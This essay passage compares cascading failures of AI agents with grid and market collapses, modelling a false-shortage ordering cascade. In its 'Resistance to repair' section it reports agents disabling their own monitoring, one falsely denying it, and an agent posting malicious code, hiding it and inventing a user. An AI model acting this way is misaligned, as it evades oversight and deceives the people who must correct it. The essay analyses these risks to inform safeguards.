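A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from all users at once, whereas no one could have reset every relay in Ohio within minutes. In July 2026 OpenAI took down a model its staff were using so it could test the model further. An employee quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, considered this a good sign for safety because the withdrawal had slowed the company's own work.

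Withdrawing a model stops new actions but does not reverse completed ones. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for developers, warns that an agent may finish an action before monitoring identifies a problem, and that "a stopped request does not undo earlier actions". A company might also hesitate to withdraw a model suddenly, because doing so could disrupt everyone who depends on it at the same time, as CrowdStrike's faulty file did to its customers.

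Nobody can withdraw an open model in this way, because users run their own copies. Germany's solar inverters posed a similar problem, since installers had to change them one at a time, but the local network companies knew where the inverters were. A stolen model would be as hard to withdraw as an open one, and Christiano told Patel that security at the leading laboratories is not strong enough to prevent theft. Central control therefore makes a long cascade less likely among hosted models but not open ones, and it does little to stop a cascade that is over in minutes.

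### Resistance to repair

No relay has ever prevented an engineer from changing its settings, but in October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two cases in which its agents had weakened the systems that monitor them. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that one agent switched off alerts to the company's security team, treating an earlier instruction not to send messages as a reason to do so. The other removed monitoring from a program it was moving so that it would match an existing design, then falsely told the user that it had not. Both agents had considered whether to keep the safeguards, but interpreted routine coding instructions as permission to weaken them.

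OpenAI had also seen agents launch software with monitoring switched off in several other cases, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026). The company said it had no "satisfying explanation" and was developing tests to find out whether its models were following instructions too eagerly or tended to evade monitoring. The false denial fits evasion better than eagerness, although models also make false statements by mistake. A handful of cases cannot settle the question unless we also know how often agents did similar work and left the monitoring on.

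The agent's behavior would matter in a cascade under either explanation. FirstEnergy's alarm program had no motive when it stalled in 2003, but the missing alarms still kept operators from acting. The motive matters more when choosing a fix. A clearer instruction might be enough for an agent that is too eager, but an agent that evades monitoring might look for another way to evade it.

Field describes a stronger example from Christiano's lectures. In a safety test by Britain's AI Security Institute, an agent built on Anthropic's Claude model posted malicious code to complete its task. When a person stood in the way, it hid what it had done and invented another user to support its request. The agent was pursuing a task that people had given it, so the case is not evidence that it sought influence for its own sake, but it did work against someone who could have stopped it. Resistance like this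 would make cascades longer and harder to reverse, though not necessarily more frequent.

### A thousand purchasing agents and a false shortage

Suppose 1,000 companies buy the same filter from one supplier. Each uses 10 a week, keeps 5 spare, and has an AI agent that places an order every Monday. The supplier can ship 10,000 filters a week and divides them among the companies in proportion to their outstanding orders. Every Monday evening it publishes the delivery time in weeks, which is the number of filters on order divided by 10,000. Normally this is one week.

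Under a fixed rule, each agent orders 10 filters, or 30 if the last published delivery time was more than two weeks. A false newspaper report of a shortage has no effect, because the rule does not use newspapers. But if the false report arrives as a faulty entry that lists a delivery time of four weeks, each agent orders 30.

| Monday | Delivery time the agents see | New orders | Filters on order | True delivery time |
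|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 weeks (false) | 30,000 | 30,000 | 3 weeks |
| Second | 3 weeks | 30,000 | 50,000 | 5 weeks |
| Third | 5 weeks | 30,000 | 70,000 | 7 weeks |

The supplier corrects the entry on the first evening, but by then the orders have caused a real delay of three weeks, and the rule keeps enlarging it. Each company still gets 10 filters a week, since all have increased their orders equally. This harms the supplier, which might expand its factory to meet demand that does not exist. It also harms other buyers, since someone who continued to order 10 filters by hand would get about 3 in the first week. An engineer who knew the rule could have predicted all this and raised the threshold above three weeks.

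If the agents all use the same learned model and read the false report in a newspaper, the outcome depends on how many of them treat it as true and order 30.

| Share that believe the report | Delivery time | Filters received that week by an agent that orders 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.1 weeks | 9.1 |
| 40% | 1.8 weeks | 5.6 |
| 80% | 2.6 weeks | 3.8 |

With 5 spare filters, a company needs to receive at least 5 that week. An agent that knows the report is false can safely order 10 if no more than half of the other agents believe the report. If it expects more than half to believe the report, it should order extra too. All the agents may then order 30, even though some know there is no shortage.

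Nobody can look up in advance what share of the agents will believe the report, and a small change in its wording might change that share. The share could also change a lot if some agents have different information. If half the agents can also see that the supplier's warehouse is full, perhaps only 5 percent of them believe the report, compared with 80 percent of the rest. The overall share is then 42.5 percent, and the others have no reason to join in.

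The outcome depends on how the agents interpret the delay. If they all ordered 30 but recognise that their own orders caused the delay, they can skip the next two orders, and the delivery time returns to one week by the third Monday. If they take the delay as proof of a shortage, they order 30 again, and the result is the same as under the fixed rule. In Gennotte and Leland's model of the 1987 crash, traders similarly mistake mechanical selling for a sign of bad news.

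The provider could withdraw the model from all 1,000 companies, but the supplier would still have the extra orders until someone cancelled them. In the meantime, the companies would have to order by hand.

### Lessons on correlation, speed and recovery

The lesson of 1987 is to compare the systems' combined response with what others can absorb. It also applies to linked AI agents, as long as tests are a fair guide to how the agents behave in use. No single test can establish that, so Reid and colleagues recommend combining simulations, records of real use and deliberate attempts to make the agents fail, and increasing the agents' exposure in stages. Like the staged rollout of software, a staged increase finds only faults that appear while few people are exposed.

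Safeguards can fail together too. The researchers Dung and Mai argue that adding layers of protection helps only to the extent that the layers fail for different reasons. The same false report could mislead both the agents and a monitor built on the same model. Gradient Institute suggests adding human review and checks based on fixed rules.

Several of the older cases moved too fast for people to intervene, so protection had to be automatic and in place beforehand. Suppose the filter supplier accepts no more than 15 filters per company each week. The delivery time after the first Monday is then at most 1.5 weeks, below the fixed rule's threshold of two. An agent that orders 10 filters gets at least 6.7, so it doesn't need to join a rush. The limit works under both the fixed rule and the learned model, and the supplier doesn't need to know how the agents make decisions. But the supplier must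 be able to count what each company orders, and the agents must be unable to change the limit or avoid it by ordering under another name. The cases of weakened monitoring and the invented user are reasons to put such limits outside the agents' control.

Recovery has usually depended on something the failure did not reach. In 2025 Spain restored much of its power with help from neighbouring areas, and in 2024 technicians at ECU Health repaired computers by hand. Recovering from a failure of AI agents would require staff and simpler systems that can do the essential work without the agents, which assumes that people still understand the work. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, Christiano argues that large numbers of fast AI systems could make the world hard for people to understand, and that even decisions about how to use AI may become automated. The competition that Kulveit and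 colleagues describe would also push companies to cut spare staff.

Recovery also assumes that the agents do not oppose it. According to Gibbs, Christiano warned in Toronto that a capable system could recruit human allies and leave the public unsure whether AI, a company or a government was to blame. He therefore wants developers to slow down now, before they need to, and to stay slow until they have the means to slow down later.
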